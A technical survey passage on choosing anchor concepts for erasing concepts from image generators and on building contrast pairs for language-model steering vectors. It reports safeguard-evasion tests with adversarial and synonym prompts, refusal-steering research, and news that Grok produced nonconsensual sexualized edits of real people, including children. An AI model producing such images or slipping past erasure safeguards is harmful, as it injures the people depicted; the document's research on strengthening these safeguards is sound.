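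They tested this by erasing five easily recognized classes at once and keeping five others, in four different combinations. With the new method, the classifier's top five guesses included the kept class in 95.6% of images, against 79.9% for the next best method and 97.6% for the unedited model. Erasure was slightly weaker, with the targets absent from the top five guesses in 95.7% of images, compared with 96.1% for that next best method and 100% for Unified Concept Editing, which preserved the other classes in only 49.5% of images. Counting only the classifier's top guess, the new method preserved the kept classes in 73.6% of images, against 55.2% for its nearest rival.

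One can't attribute the 16-point gain to a better choice of replacement, because this comparison varies more than the anchor. The replacement is a mixture that changes during training, and the method also protects whatever replacement it has just found. The rival methods differ in their training procedures too.

A side experiment is more informative about the choice of replacement because it kept the algorithm the same and varied only the vocabulary from which the 100 candidates came.

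| Source of candidates | Target gone | Other classes kept |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet's 1,000 classes | 93.5% | 94.4% |
| 3,000 common English words | 87.7% | 85.4% |
| CLIP's 49,408 word pieces | 85.0% | 87.6% |
| ChatGPT's list of things resembling the target | 41.8% | 96.5% |

ChatGPT's list preserved the other classes best but failed to erase the target. For "church", it led the search to "chapel", "altar room" and "shrine", and the model went on drawing churches. With the ImageNet list, the search started near the target and drifted toward less related concepts. A developer who asks a language model for anchors should therefore ask for things that nobody would mistake for the target, and then check the suggestions.

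The choice of replacement mattered less for artists. A ChatGPT list of styles close to the artist's erased the artist's style about as well as the list of common English words and did less damage to other artists' styles. These differences are harder to interpret, because the authors had no reliable detector for style and relied on CLIP's score for how well the image matched the prompt.

The method also has trouble with large batches. When Bui and colleagues erased all 25 NetFive concepts together, the version with the ImageNet list kept 91.8% of the other concepts, but the targets disappeared from only 65.6% of images. Using the list of common words instead raised erasure to 80.2% but cut preservation to 73.9%. Unified Concept Editing erased all the targets, along with nearly all the concepts it should have kept.

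### Siblings that exclude the target

*Beyond Fixed Anchors* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), later revised and retitled *SELECT*, also recommends siblings, as long as they lack the target's defining features. The ten-target experiment mentioned earlier is in the revised paper, and its targets include Pikachu, Hello Kitty, Mickey Mouse, a corgi, a knife and the Eiffel Tower. In the table below, suppression is the fall in a score for how strongly the target still shows, and damage is the corresponding fall for its neighbors. The last column is the ratio of the two.

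| Kind of anchor | Suppression of target | Damage to neighbors | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target under another description | 4.2% | 1.4% | 3.1 |
| Look-alike | 10.1% | 2.0% | 5.1 |
| Parent or empty prompt | 12.9% | 2.6% | 5.0 |
| Sibling | 15.5% | 2.3% | 6.8 |
| Unrelated | 25.3% | 4.5% | 5.6 |

Siblings suppressed the target more than the parent or empty anchors did and harmed its neighbors slightly less. Unrelated anchors suppressed the target most and did the most damage, which is expected if both effects grow with the size of the gap. The score appears to be an image-text similarity, on which even an unrelated picture gets well above zero, so a 15.5% fall can be a large visible change. The table combines the parent with the empty prompt, so it doesn't show which was worse.

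The categories are also loosely defined. The siblings for "cat" were a raccoon, an elephant, a giraffe, a bear, a wolf and a rabbit, while the tiger and the lynx counted as look-alikes. For "corgi", the dachshund was a look-alike in this experiment but the recommended sibling in the next one. The safer conclusion is that a moderately close anchor with a different appearance works well, whichever label it gets.

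To find such an anchor, SELECT first uses a language model to list siblings of the target. It then ranks them with BERT, an older language model that fills in blanks in sentences. If the target is a car, SELECT takes words that go with cars and measures how strongly BERT predicts them in sentences such as "a key visual cue of a train is ...", compared with the same sentence about a car. The ratio was 0.27 for a train, 0.34 for a bus, 0.89 for a motorcycle and 1.34 for a truck. Candidates with high ratios share the target's associations, and with them the target reappears more often in sample images of scenes where one would expect it. From the candidates with low ratios, SELECT chooses the one that makes the most natural sentence when it replaces the target in a prompt. The search takes about four seconds.

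Both checks use text only. They can't detect an image model that draws something unexpected for a phrase that reads perfectly well.

Zhang and colleagues then compared their chosen siblings with fixed anchors on nine targets. For example, they mapped cat to dog, pig to sheep, garbage truck to excavator, banana to avocado and Spider-Man to Batman. A classifier still recognized the target in 45.9% of images with a null anchor, 35.6% with a fixed general anchor and 0.5% with the chosen sibling.

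That is a big difference, but the general anchor for objects was the word "ground", which is unrelated to cats, so this experiment doesn't test the parent category "animal". The conditions also differed in which concepts the editing method was set to preserve. When "cat" was erased, these were raccoon, lion, tiger, bear and wolf for SELECT, and piano, keyboard, toaster, microphone and projector for the fixed-anchor versions. This favors SELECT in any comparison of damage to nearby concepts.

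An ablation (a test that removes one part of a method) could separate the two effects, but Zhang and colleagues report the results of theirs only as pictures. In one test, they erased "banana" with a sibling anchor and no list of fruit to protect, and the model drew apples, coconuts, mangoes and pineapples poorly. When they added the list, the model drew these fruits well again. The list seems to have contributed a lot, at least to preservation.

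Their tests on people and artists compare the parent and sibling more fairly, because the parent anchors were "a person" and "art" and both versions protected the same 100 names. In these tests, the sibling's advantage shrinks. With an editing method called SPEED, a detector still recognized the erased celebrities in 24.2% of images when the anchor was "a person" and in 12.7% when it was another celebrity, and it recognized the protected celebrities about equally often. With another method, MACE, "a person" had a slightly higher combined score, 87.3 to 86.3, and preserved 79.0% of the protected celebrities instead of 76.9%. For artists, the chosen styles removed a little more of the target, while "art" preserved slightly more of the other artists and gave better general image quality. When everything else is equal, choosing a sibling over the parent therefore looks like a modest trade-off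 rather than a clear improvement.

The choice of anchor also matters more for some targets than for others. Across seven kinds of anchor, 35% of anchors failed to reduce an artist's style by a set minimum, compared with 11% for objects. A famous character may also be easier to remove under its official name than under a synonym. In the first version of the paper, when the prompt used the name Pikachu, the classifier recognized the character in 5.8% of images with a null anchor, 0.8% with a general one and 3.3% with a sibling. When the prompt used a synonym, the figures were 70%, 73% and 41%.

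### When the neighbors suffer anyway

In *Erasing More Than Intended?*, Amara, Humayun and colleagues (2025) are more skeptical. Their benchmark, EraseBench, covers over 100 concepts and tests how erasing a concept affects things that look like it, belong to the same category or usually appear alongside it, such as the moon when the target is the sun. They tested five erasure methods, using an empty anchor wherever a method needed one.

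Erasing an artist did the most damage to similar concepts. CLIP recognized styles similar to the erased artist's in 69.0% of the original model's images. After erasure, that fell to between 22.8% and 61.0%, depending on the method. For instance, erasing Edgar Degas visibly changed the paintings the model produced for Mary Cassatt. For objects, recognition of look-alikes fell from 85.0% to between 64.3% and 82.7%.

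Erasing a concept can distort images of related concepts even when they remain recognizable. Erasing "cat" lowered an automatic score for images of related concepts from 87.7 to below 75, where a higher score means less distortion. Eleven people who compared pairs of images also preferred those from the unedited model. A developer who counts only correct classifications would miss this loss of quality.

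Unified Concept Editing preserved neighbors best in EraseBench but was among the worst in the tests by Bui and colleagues. The difference seems to reflect a trade-off between erasing targets and preserving their neighbors. In EraseBench, the method left object targets recognizable in 41.8% of images, whereas Bui and colleagues erased five classes at once and found none still recognizable. Neither ranking is very informative without the erasure rate.

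Amara and colleagues tried two specific anchors, "Post-Impressionism" for Van Gogh and "Internet meme" for Grumpy Cat. The models still had trouble with related concepts, and they conclude that anchors don't consistently help. This is a weak test of the advice to use a close sibling, because it has only two cases, shown in pictures, and neither anchor is a sibling. Post-Impressionism is a movement to which Van Gogh belongs, and "Internet meme" describes how Grumpy Cat became famous rather than what she looks like. The two cases do show that adding a plausible anchor doesn't guarantee an improvement.

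Their experiment with lists of protected concepts is more worrying. When they erased "cat" and added concepts such as tiger and panther to the list one at a time, the model got better at generating the neighboring concepts but gradually began to generate cats again.

The formula for Unified Concept Editing predicts this too. Suppose the text vectors have length one, the target and its neighbor have a cosine of 0.8, and a weak penalty of 0.1 discourages change in every direction. If the list of concepts to preserve is empty, the target moves 91% of the way to the anchor, and the neighbor moves by 73% of the same distance. Adding the neighbor to the list cuts its movement to 14%, but also cuts the target's to 81%. Each further neighbor close to the target reduces the target's movement more, so a short list of the neighbors that matter most is probably better than a long one.

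### Building a direction while the image forms

*Differential Vector Erasure* avoids permanent damage by leaving the model's weights unchanged. It works on Flux, an image generator based on *flow matching*. At each step, a flow-matching model predicts a velocity rather than noise. The velocity is the direction in which the half-formed image should move.

At every step, the method runs the model with the anchor prompt and with the target prompt on the same half-formed image, and subtracts:

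$$\Delta v = v(\text{anchor}) - v(\text{target})$$

It then measures how far the velocity for the user's own prompt points along this direction, with the score s = v(user)·Δv/‖Δv‖. A very negative score means that the image is heading toward the target. Only when s falls below a threshold τ does the method correct the velocity, by adding

$$\gamma(\tau - s)\,\frac{\Delta v}{\|\Delta v\|}$$

where γ sets the strength. The threshold prevents it from interfering with every prompt that happens to score slightly below zero.

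A small example shows what the anchor changes. In this example, each velocity has three perpendicular components: being a cat, Grumpy Cat's own look and a Siamese look. Grumpy Cat is (1, 1, 0), an ordinary cat is (1, 0, 0), a Siamese is (1, 0, 1) and an empty prompt is (0, 0, 0). We set τ to 0 and γ to 1.

| Anchor | Δv | Grumpy Cat prompt after correction | Ordinary cat prompt after correction |
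|---|---|---|---|
| Empty prompt | (−1, −1, 0) | (0, 0, 0) | (0.5, −0.5, 0) |
| Cat | (0, −1, 0) | (1, 0, 0) | (1, 0, 0) |
| Siamese | (0, −1, 1) | (1, 0.5, 0.5) | (1, 0, 0) |

With the empty anchor, Grumpy Cat stops being a cat and the ordinary cat loses half of its cat component, because the direction includes what all cats share. With either of the other anchors, that shared part cancels and the ordinary cat is unchanged. The parent anchor removes Grumpy Cat's look completely. The sibling anchor leaves half of it at this strength, because part of the direction points toward Siamese. Doubling γ completes the change to a Siamese, but with the parent anchor it would overshoot to (1, −1, 0), so a developer who changes the anchor should tune the strength again.

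This example favors the parent more than the experiments on Stable Diffusion do, because it assumes that "cat" means an average cat with no features of its own. A real model's response to "cat" has a typical pose, fur color and setting, and these all affect the difference.

The method requires two extra runs of the network per step for each target. A developer can reduce this by averaging the direction over sample prompts in advance and reusing it. Several targets can each have their own anchor, and the program adds up their corrections.

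### When the replacement contains the target

A parent category is a bad anchor if the model's usual picture of it is the target. Suppose a company wants to remove Mickey Mouse and chooses "cartoon mouse" as the anchor. If the model often draws Mickey for that phrase, the training teaches it to keep drawing Mickey. The term that protects the anchor in Kumari and colleagues' objective makes this worse, because it keeps training the model on pictures generated from the anchor prompt.

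In their ten-target experiment, Zhang and colleagues classed phrases such as "cartoon mouse" for Mickey Mouse, "yellow cartoon mouse" for Pikachu and "white cartoon cat" for Hello Kitty as overlapping with the target. These anchors and closer synonyms together suppressed the target by only 4.2% on average, the weakest result of the five kinds. Kumari and colleagues had the same problem with memorized images, because many harmless-looking paraphrases still produced the forbidden picture.

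The remedy is to inspect the images the unedited model generates for a candidate before using it. Bui and colleagues identified synonyms this way, counting a phrase as a synonym if a classifier placed the target among its top five predictions for more than half of the phrase's images. Every image generated from "cathedral" or "basilica" counted as a church. A company trying to erase a character would want to reject candidates at a much lower threshold than half, and would probably need people to judge the images, since few classifiers can recognize the character.

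The same generic phrases can bring the target back after a successful erasure. After Kumari and colleagues erased Van Gogh, the prompt "starry night painting" still produced his painting, so they erased that phrase too. Bui and colleagues tested Kumari and colleagues' method and found that the target was missing from the classifier's top five guesses for 96.8% of images when the prompt used the target's usual name, but for only 67.4% when it used a synonym. A phrase that fails as an anchor therefore often belongs on the list of targets.

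The easiest sibling to find for a trademarked character is another trademarked character. SELECT's replacement for Spider-Man was Batman, and its siblings for Pikachu included Charmander, Kirby and Hello Kitty. This is fine for measuring erasure, but it gives the company a new rights holder to worry about. Replacing a celebrity with another celebrity is no better, because someone who asks for one real person gets an image of another. A description at the same level of detail, such as "a superhero in a plain green suit", may be as close as a sibling without belonging to another rights holder. None of these experiments tested such descriptions for characters, so they need checking like any other candidate.

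### An order for making the choice

1. Write down what a user who asks for the target should get instead. For R2D2 that might be some other small robot, and for a living painter a picture of the same subject in no particular person's style. This rules out the empty prompt for most characters and artists, except as a baseline.

2. List the target's other names, common misspellings, famous works and generic descriptions. Generate images from each with the unedited model. Any that regularly produce the target should join the list of things to erase.

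3. Collect candidate anchors: the parent category and perhaps five to ten siblings that look clearly different from the target. Leave out protected characters, real people and anything else on the erasure list. For characters, write some unbranded descriptions as well.

4. Generate a few hundred images from every candidate and discard those that show the target, another protected character or a badly drawn mess. Put each survivor into ordinary prompts in place of the target, and drop the ones that make nonsense of the scene.

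5. Start with the closest sibling that is left. For an object this will often be enough. For an artist, give the parent ("a painting") an equal chance, because the evidence there is a trade between removing the style and preserving other people's. If every good sibling belongs to someone, use an unbranded description or an uncontaminated parent.

6. Choose a few neighbors to protect, such as BB8 when erasing R2D2. Use the same list for every anchor in the comparison, or it will be impossible to tell which of the two made the difference.

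7. Run the erasure with the sibling, the parent and the empty prompt, and tune the strength separately for each. Compare them at similar rates of erasure, counting prompts that use the other names from step 2, and look at the neighbors' pictures as well as their scores. If the target survives with the sibling, try a slightly more distant one before increasing the strength. If the neighbors suffer, try a closer one.

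8. When erasing many targets, check the anchors against one another and test the combined model again. An anchor that worked alone can fail in a batch, especially among artists or celebrities, where one target's best replacement may be a close neighbor of another target.

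## Choosing the acceptable side for nudity

Almost any ordinary cat will do as the acceptable side for Grumpy Cat, but the acceptable side for nudity is harder to choose. The obvious choice, "clothed", covers everything from a ski suit to a bikini and leaves out acceptable pictures without clothes, such as a life drawing, an illustration in a medical textbook or a bare foot. If the forbidden prompt is "a nude woman at a lake", a developer could contrast it with at least four things.

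| Acceptable side | What differs besides nudity | Likely consequence |
|---|---|---|
| A woman in a summer dress at a lake | Most of the visible skin | The edit treats swimmers and bathers as partly forbidden |
| A woman in a swimsuit at a lake | Very little | Swimmers are safer, but nearly nude pictures are too |
| "A woman at a lake" | Whatever clothes the model gives her by default | The line depends on what the model usually draws |
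| An empty prompt | The woman and the lake | Ordinary pictures of women may suffer |

These are predictions from the subtraction described earlier, and the experiments below test only some of them.

All four put nakedness itself on the forbidden side, so none of them protects a life drawing or a guide to breast self-examination. To keep such pictures, a developer has to include them in the contrast class and narrow the target, for example to sexual images. Bare feet are easier, because they stay out of the difference between the two sides if barefoot people are about equally common in both.

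### When a bikini is on the forbidden side

In late December 2025, users of the social network X began tagging xAI's chatbot Grok under other people's photos with requests such as "put her in a bikini". According to Michigan Public's *Elon Musk's X faces bans and investigations over nonconsensual bikini images* (2026), Grok complied with many of these requests, and some of the pictures showed children. Fortune (2026) reported that requests for a "transparent bikini" still worked on 6 January. It's unclear whether a ban on nudity alone would cover such images.

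On 14 January X announced a rule against "the editing of images of real people in revealing clothing such as bikinis", as quoted in both Kapoor's *Musk's xAI curbs sexually explicit image generation in Grok* (2026) and Bloomberg's *XAI Blocks Grok From Making Sexualized Images of Real People* (2026). The rule applied to all users, including paying ones. A second rule stopped users from generating pictures of real people in bikinis or underwear wherever that is illegal.

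On the same day, Musk said in a post reproduced by Newswav that Grok's adult setting should allow upper-body nudity for imaginary adults but not real ones, with variations by region. So the company allowed an imaginary adult with a bare chest and forbade a real person in a bikini. Ranking pictures by how much skin they show can't produce that rule, because it also depends on whether the person is real. A developer could first detect whether a request edits a photo of a real person, then contrast revealing clothes with ordinary ones only among the requests that do.

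It is also unclear whether the wording forbids putting someone into a bikini or making any edit to a photo of someone already wearing one, such as removing a stranger from a beach snapshot. Whoever writes the examples has to settle this first, because the snapshot could go on either side. The law is also changing. Vergnolle (2026) notes in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act* that a European Union ban on AI nudification tools took effect in the first week of December 2026.

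### Training a text encoder on pairs

TEA (Text Encoder Alignment), Farashah and colleagues' method of retraining only the text encoder, starts from 50 explicit prompts. A language model wrote these and five harmless partners for each, for 250 pairs in total. The partners vary in how much clothing they describe. For a prompt about a nude woman standing in a lake, four partners mention a swimsuit, activewear, a "breezy dress" and hiking clothes respectively, and the fifth describes a photo of the lakeshore without mentioning a person.

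Training alternates between two networks. The encoder turns each prompt into one vector per token. The discriminator, a small network with two layers, reads each vector h and estimates the probability D(h) that it came from a forbidden prompt. After an update to the discriminator, the encoder takes a step that reduces

$$0.5\,\big\langle -\log(1 - D(h_{\text{forbidden}}))\big\rangle + \big\langle 1 - \cos(h_{\text{anchor}},\, h^{\text{old}}_{\text{anchor}})\big\rangle$$

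where the angle brackets are averages over tokens and "old" marks the original encoder's output. The first term is large when the discriminator recognizes forbidden prompts. The second is large when the encoder's output for the harmless prompts has turned away from what it was. The discriminator then trains again on the new vectors, and so on for two passes through the pairs, which take about five seconds on one GPU.

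The discriminator processes every token, including those that both prompts share. In "a nude woman in a forest", the encoder mixes information from "nude" into the vectors for "woman" and "forest", where the image network can use it. When Farashah and colleagues applied the first term only to the words that name nudity, ten times as many test prompts still produced nudity.

Farashah and colleagues describe the anchors as specifying the safe side rather than a replacement, because a forbidden prompt only has to cross the discriminator's boundary, not match its own partner.

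That is correct for any single anchor, but it's less clear for the whole set. The paper's own analysis shows that ideal training would give the vectors of forbidden prompts the same distribution as those of the anchors, so the set as a whole would act as a replacement. The second term also directly protects only the anchors, so training preserves the response to swimwear if the anchors include it, but not if they are all long dresses.

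### Clothing anchors against deletion

If the anchors were replacements, removing clothing words from them should weaken the erasure. Farashah and colleagues tested this with a second set of anchors made by deletion, so that "naked woman standing at the beach" became "woman standing at the beach". They added light paraphrases but no clothing words, and kept the number of pairs and all training settings the same.

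They tested both versions on three published collections of prompts designed to get around safeguards. They checked the images with NudeNet, an automatic detector of exposed body parts. The nudity rates below are averages across the three collections.

| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | Images with nudity | Match to ordinary prompts (higher is better) | Distance from reference images (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
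| Before erasure | 92.58% | 31.51 | – |
| Clothing anchors | 1.14% | 30.65 | 46.50 |
| Deletion anchors | 2.50% | 30.65 | 45.36 |

Erasure works almost as well without any clothing in the anchors. Most of the difference comes from one collection, where the rate rose from 1.20% to 4.00%. In the other two, the difference appears to be one image each, judging by the percentages. The comparison is also imperfect because the "clothing" set already contained a few anchors that don't mention clothes, such as "portrait of a woman picking flowers".

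The wording of the anchors therefore seems to matter little for removing nudity. The experiment doesn't show what happens to acceptable pictures that resemble the forbidden ones. The two quality measures used 1,000 captions of everyday scenes, which would reveal little about whether the model can still draw a life class or a medical illustration. Some of the test prompts also describe paintings, and the evaluation counts any nudity the detector finds in the results as a failure, so it treats artistic nudes as forbidden.

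### A woman taking a bath

Farashah and colleagues also prove a bound on how much nudity can remain:

$$R_{\text{forbidden}} \le R_{\text{anchor}} + \tfrac{1}{2}d$$

Each R is the probability that the edited model produces nudity for a prompt of that kind. The quantity d depends on a large class of classifiers that flag prompts as forbidden based on their text vectors. It is twice the largest absolute difference, over all classifiers in the class, between the share of forbidden prompts flagged and the share of anchors flagged. So ½d is 0 when no classifier in the class can tell the two kinds of prompt apart, and 1 when some classifier separates them perfectly.

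TEA leaves the image network unchanged, so the chance of nudity depends only on the text vectors. For any cut-off between 0 and 1, the rule that flags every prompt whose chance of nudity is above the cut-off is one of the classifiers, so it can flag forbidden prompts more often than anchors by at most ½d. Averaged over all cut-offs, the share of prompts flagged in each group equals that group's risk, so the two risks also differ by at most ½d.

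Deleting "nude" from a prompt doesn't always leave a safe one. Farashah and colleagues give the example "a woman taking a bath". Suppose a tenth of the anchors are like this and produce nudity 30% of the time, while the rest never do. The anchor risk is then 3%. If the best classifier flags 55% of forbidden prompts and 50% of anchors, the bound is 3% + 5% = 8%. Perfect training would bring the second term, ½d, to zero, but the forbidden prompts would still produce nudity 3% of the time, because identical distributions have identical risks.

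As with "cartoon mouse" and Mickey Mouse, the preservation term doesn't help. Farashah and colleagues think such anchors explain the slightly worse result with deletion. That is plausible, but they didn't test it by removing the ambiguous anchors.

Dropping every bathing scene would lower the anchor risk but leave bathing unprotected. Rewriting the scenes is probably better, for instance as "a woman in a bathrobe running a bath". Checking the new anchor takes many images, because a single image can be misleading. *Weeding Out Bad Seeds* (2026) tested models that had already undergone erasure, using prompts that looked safe with one random starting noise and trying 20 others. Nudity returned in 4% to 25% of the images, depending on which of four erasure methods was used.

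Deletion is even riskier with image generators compressed to work in a few steps. In *Enabling Preference-driven Unlearning in Few-step Distilled Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, Patel, Fang and colleagues (2026) found that these generators can produce unsafe pictures even when the prompt doesn't ask for them.

Even with clean anchors, the bound covers only forbidden prompts like those in the distribution used for d, and an attacker's strange strings may come from a different distribution. It's also hard to measure d. Farashah and colleagues trained linear classifiers on the encoder's outputs and found that the two kinds of prompt became harder to separate at every layer, but a more complex classifier might still separate them. The low rates on adversarial prompts are therefore separate evidence and don't follow from the bound.

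### Replacements that keep the feet

Bui and colleagues used their automatic search to find replacements for "nudity", such as "model", "drawing" and "toy". They then generated images from 4,703 prompts covering sexual, violent and racist content. At a confidence cut-off of 0.5, NudeNet detected exposed body parts in 1.53% of the images, compared with 1.70% to 9.27% for four other methods.

The new method beat its best rival by about eight images, but that lead depends on the cut-off. At 0.3, which counts less certain detections, the rival did better, with 3.64% against 5.06%. The new method did score better on general image quality. Its 1.53% shouldn't be compared with TEA's 1.14%, because most of these 4,703 prompts don't produce nudity even in the unedited model, where the most common detection, exposed female breasts, occurred in only about 7% of images.

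The new method left fewer sensitive body parts than the two rivals in that comparison, but more feet. Bui and colleagues point out that the replacement words are strongly associated with feet and more weakly with breasts and genitals. Since the method protects its replacement from change, it would protect feet too. This explanation rests on similarity scores rather than an experiment that varied the words, but it fits the principle that whatever the two sides share tends to survive.

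The replacements "drawing" and "toy" change the medium, so a user who asks for a photograph might get a sketch, and nudes are common in drawings. The search optimizes for erasing one concept while preserving others, not for what the user should see.

### Pairs of images

Two prompts can match only in the details they mention, so changing "naked" to "dressed" may also change the person, the pose and the room in the generated image. If "naked" tends to produce bedrooms and "dressed" tends to produce studio portraits, the setting becomes a confound.

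Park, Yun and colleagues (2024) avoided this problem in *Direct Unlearning Optimization for Robust and Safe Text-to-Image Models* by pairing images. They generated a picture from the prompt "naked", added noise up to three quarters of the way through the model's noise schedule, and then removed it with "dressed" as the prompt and "naked" as the negative prompt. The partially noised picture still contains the broad composition, so the second image keeps roughly the same layout while the clothing changes. Pose, lighting and background can stay fixed without being described. The match is approximate because that much noise destroys fine detail, possibly including the face.

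For training, they added known noise n to both images and compared the edited model's error in predicting it with the original model's:

$$\Delta(x) = \|n - \epsilon'(x)\|^2 - \|n - \epsilon(x)\|^2$$

Here x is the noisy image, and ε′ and ε are the predictions of the edited and original models. Training reduces Δ for the dressed picture relative to the nude one, which makes the model better at reconstructing the dressed picture and worse at reconstructing the nude one. If training used only the nude picture, the model could also unlearn women or forests. The dressed picture contains the same woman and forest, so including it counteracts this for everything the two pictures share. A separate term keeps the model's prediction for pure noise unchanged.

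The method uses pairs of images, so it doesn't depend on listing synonyms for nudity. Park and colleagues did not change the layers that read the prompt. Nearly 90% of attacks failed to produce nudity. About 64 pairs were enough, and adding more made little difference.

All the pairs came from the same two words, so the acceptable side was whatever the model draws for "dressed". If that is mostly full outfits, the dressed pictures don't protect bare skin, which a swimmer shares with the nude pictures. Park and colleagues acknowledge that the model may get worse at drawing concepts that look too similar to the target, and suggest adding pairs that include them. For nudity, that could mean editing some of the nude pictures to add swimwear instead of full clothing.

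Erasure depends on the training objective as well as the image pairs. Patel and colleagues used the same kind of pairs on generators that work in two to eight steps, where the usual objective, noise-prediction error, removed much less nudity. They had to replace it with a measure of how consistently the model predicts the finished image from one step to the next.

### Pairs that show mostly women

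The ten explicit prompts that Farashah and colleagues published as examples all describe women, and they report that women dominate the full set. The edit still reduced detections of male body parts about as much as those of female ones. On the same 4,703 prompts that Bui and colleagues used, NudeNet's detections fell by more than 99%, leaving eight.

This makes sense if gender cancels, since the harmless partners also describe women. With a general pool of everyday captions, gender wouldn't have cancelled, and ordinary pictures of women might have changed. There is a hint of this in a test by Park and colleagues. They erased nudity with Unified Concept Editing, which usually maps nudity to an empty prompt and so cancels nothing about the person. Pictures for the prompt "woman" then differed from the original model's by an average of 0.42 on a perceptual scale where 0 means identical, compared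 with 0.31 for "man". Other explanations for this gap are possible.

Results for women and men still need separate checks. In early January, NPR reporters found that Grok had stopped producing images of scantily clad women but sometimes still produced images of men in bikinis, according to Michigan Public. The reporters didn't establish why. The definition of nudity can also differ by gender. For example, Park and colleagues counted exposed female breasts but not bare male chests.

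### When the detector counts bare shoulders

Most of these figures depend on NudeNet, which makes mistakes near the line between nude and clothed. Farashah and colleagues noticed this when they put their retrained text encoders into FLUX.1-dev, a newer image generator. NudeNet still flagged nudity in 48.10% of images from one collection of adversarial prompts. When they looked at examples of these "successful attacks", they found clothed people whose upper chests, midriffs and shoulders had triggered the detector.

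They rechecked the images with LlavaGuard, a model that rates a whole picture against a list of safety categories. The rate fell from 48.10% to 16.46% for that collection and from about 13% to below 1% for the other two. LlavaGuard may also be wrong. For one collection, it flagged 11.50% of the unedited FLUX model's images, while NudeNet flagged 67.90%. Some of that gap could be nudity that LlavaGuard missed or rated as acceptable.

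These errors can also affect the contrast class. Park and colleagues screened their pairs with NudeNet, regenerating "dressed" pictures in which it found nudity and "naked" ones in which it found none. If the detector mistakes bare shoulders for nudity, screening removes swimwear and evening dresses from the acceptable side and makes the edit stricter than the developer intended. If it misses real nudity, some ends up among the acceptable pictures, which is the bath problem again. Using the same detector for the final test would hide both mistakes. It's worth having people review a sample of both the pictures the detector rejected and those it accepted, using a written rule that covers swimwear, bathing, art and medicine.

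## Building contrast pairs for steering a language model

Text is easier to match than images because a developer who changes one word of a prompt knows which words stayed the same, while two generated images can differ in many ways that nobody notices. But the subtraction is done on the model's activations, and changing one word can alter much of what the model computes. The common ways of building the two sets differ mainly in how much they keep the same between them.

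### From one pair of words to two separate pools

*Activation addition* needs only one pair of prompts, such as the words "love" and "hate". As Akar describes it, the developer runs both prompts through the model, subtracts one activation from the other at a single layer, and adds the resulting vector at one token position while the model writes. The layer and prompt length are the same for both words, but a single pair can't average out their other differences, so the vector also contains those, such as differences in the phrases the words usually appear in.

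*Contrastive activation addition* computes a steering direction from many pairs of prompts. *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (Tan, Chanin et al., 2024) describes the usual version, in which each prompt is a question with two possible answers, (A) and (B). One copy of the prompt ends with the letter of the answer that shows the target behavior, and a second copy ends with the other letter. The developer takes the difference between the activations at the two letters and averages it over all the questions. The two copies are identical up to the final letter, so the topic, the phrasing and the text of the answers cancel out.

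The letters don't cancel automatically. If the target answer is A in a fraction p of the questions, the average difference still contains

$$(2p-1)(v_A - v_B)$$

where v_A and v_B are the directions for the two letters. At p = 1 the vector includes the full difference between "A" and "B", and at p = ½ it includes none of it. Tan and colleagues randomize the order of the answers for this reason. With 250 questions, random order typically leaves about 6% of the letter difference, so it's cleaner to put the target answer under each letter exactly half the time.

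Another method keeps the user's question and changes the instructions. The persona vectors that Anthropic researchers introduced in 2025 come from opposite *system prompts*, the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation. *PERSONA* (2026) describes an automated version in which a language model takes a description of a personality trait and writes system prompts that bring the trait out, others that suppress it, questions to ask under both, and a scoring guide. The resulting vectors worked in LLaMA-3-8B even when a small open model wrote the prompts.

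Opposite instructions can introduce their own confound. A model told to be cruel is also playing a role, so if the other side has no role, the vector may contain role-playing as well as cruelty. Giving both sides a role, one cruel and one kind, should cancel some of the role-playing. Putting both instructions in the same template, as *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (2026) does, also helps.

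The two prompts in a contrast pair can differ in much more than the trait being steered. In the examples from *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (2026), the formal prompt asks for a professional email about quarterly performance, and the informal prompt asks for a text to a friend about how the quarter went. The medium and the recipient change along with the formality, and the length of the reply probably does too. A stricter pair would ask for the same email to the same colleague, once in a formal style and once in a casual one.

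For refusal, researchers usually draw harmful and harmless prompts from two separate pools. In *What Drives Representation Steering?*, Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha (2026) use 128 harmful instructions and 128 random ones from Alpaca, a public collection of everyday requests. The two sets can differ in topic and share only the chat formatting around each instruction. They record the activation in that formatting, just after the instruction, so the token is the same for both sets.

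### How far the vector depends on the format

Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, measured how much the prompt format affects steering vectors. For each of 36 behaviors in Llama 2 7B Chat, they built vectors from the same 250 questions in seven formats. The formats differed in whether the prompt ended with an answer, whether it began with an instruction to show or avoid the behavior, and whether it included five demonstrations. They tested every vector on 500 other questions, all in the same plain format.

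Vectors from different formats had pairwise cosines between 0.07 and 0.86. Sampling noise probably doesn't explain these differences, because redrawing the questions within one format gave nearly the same vector (a cosine above 0.99) when there were at least 200 questions. Yet the formats steered about equally well on average, and none was clearly the best.

Two almost perpendicular vectors may have the same effect because each consists of a shared part that changes the behavior and a larger, format-specific part that does little. If the vectors have the same length and their format-specific parts are perpendicular to each other and to the shared part, the cosine between the vectors equals the squared length of the shared part divided by the squared length of either vector. At a cosine of 0.07, the shared part would be 26% as long as the whole vector, and adding either vector would move the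 activation the same distance in the shared part's direction.

Cheng and colleagues found something similar for refusal, though they compared vectors from three training methods rather than three contrast classes. The cosine similarities between the vectors were only 0.10 to 0.42, but the connections they acted through inside the model overlapped by roughly 90% or more. They could also set 85% to 96% of a vector's entries to zero and keep most of its effect.

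This doesn't make the formats interchangeable, because the part of a vector that has little effect on the target behavior may still change the model's tone or its accuracy on other tasks. Braun and colleagues measured only how steering shifted the model's preference between two answers, so their results would miss such changes.

The averages hide the fact that steering made the desired answer less likely for about a third of the test questions. This share ranged from 3% for the most reliable behavior to 50% for the least reliable. Steering success depended more on the behavior than on the format.

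Tan and colleagues had found the same problem earlier and traced part of it to the answer letters. They tested 40 sets of questions on Llama 2 7B Chat and Qwen 1.5 14B Chat, with the target answer split equally between A and B. Steering still worked better toward one letter, which was B in a test of openness to correction and A in a test of self-awareness. When the answers were "yes" and "no", steering toward "yes" tended to be easier. For some behaviors, these biases explained a large part of the variation between questions.

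Balancing the answer letters in the training questions removes the letter from the vector, but the model can still respond more strongly to that vector when the target answer is B. More balancing won't fix this, so the developer has to measure the effect for each letter separately and also test free-form replies, which have no letters. The two models date from 2023 and 2024, so these particular biases may not carry over to newer models.

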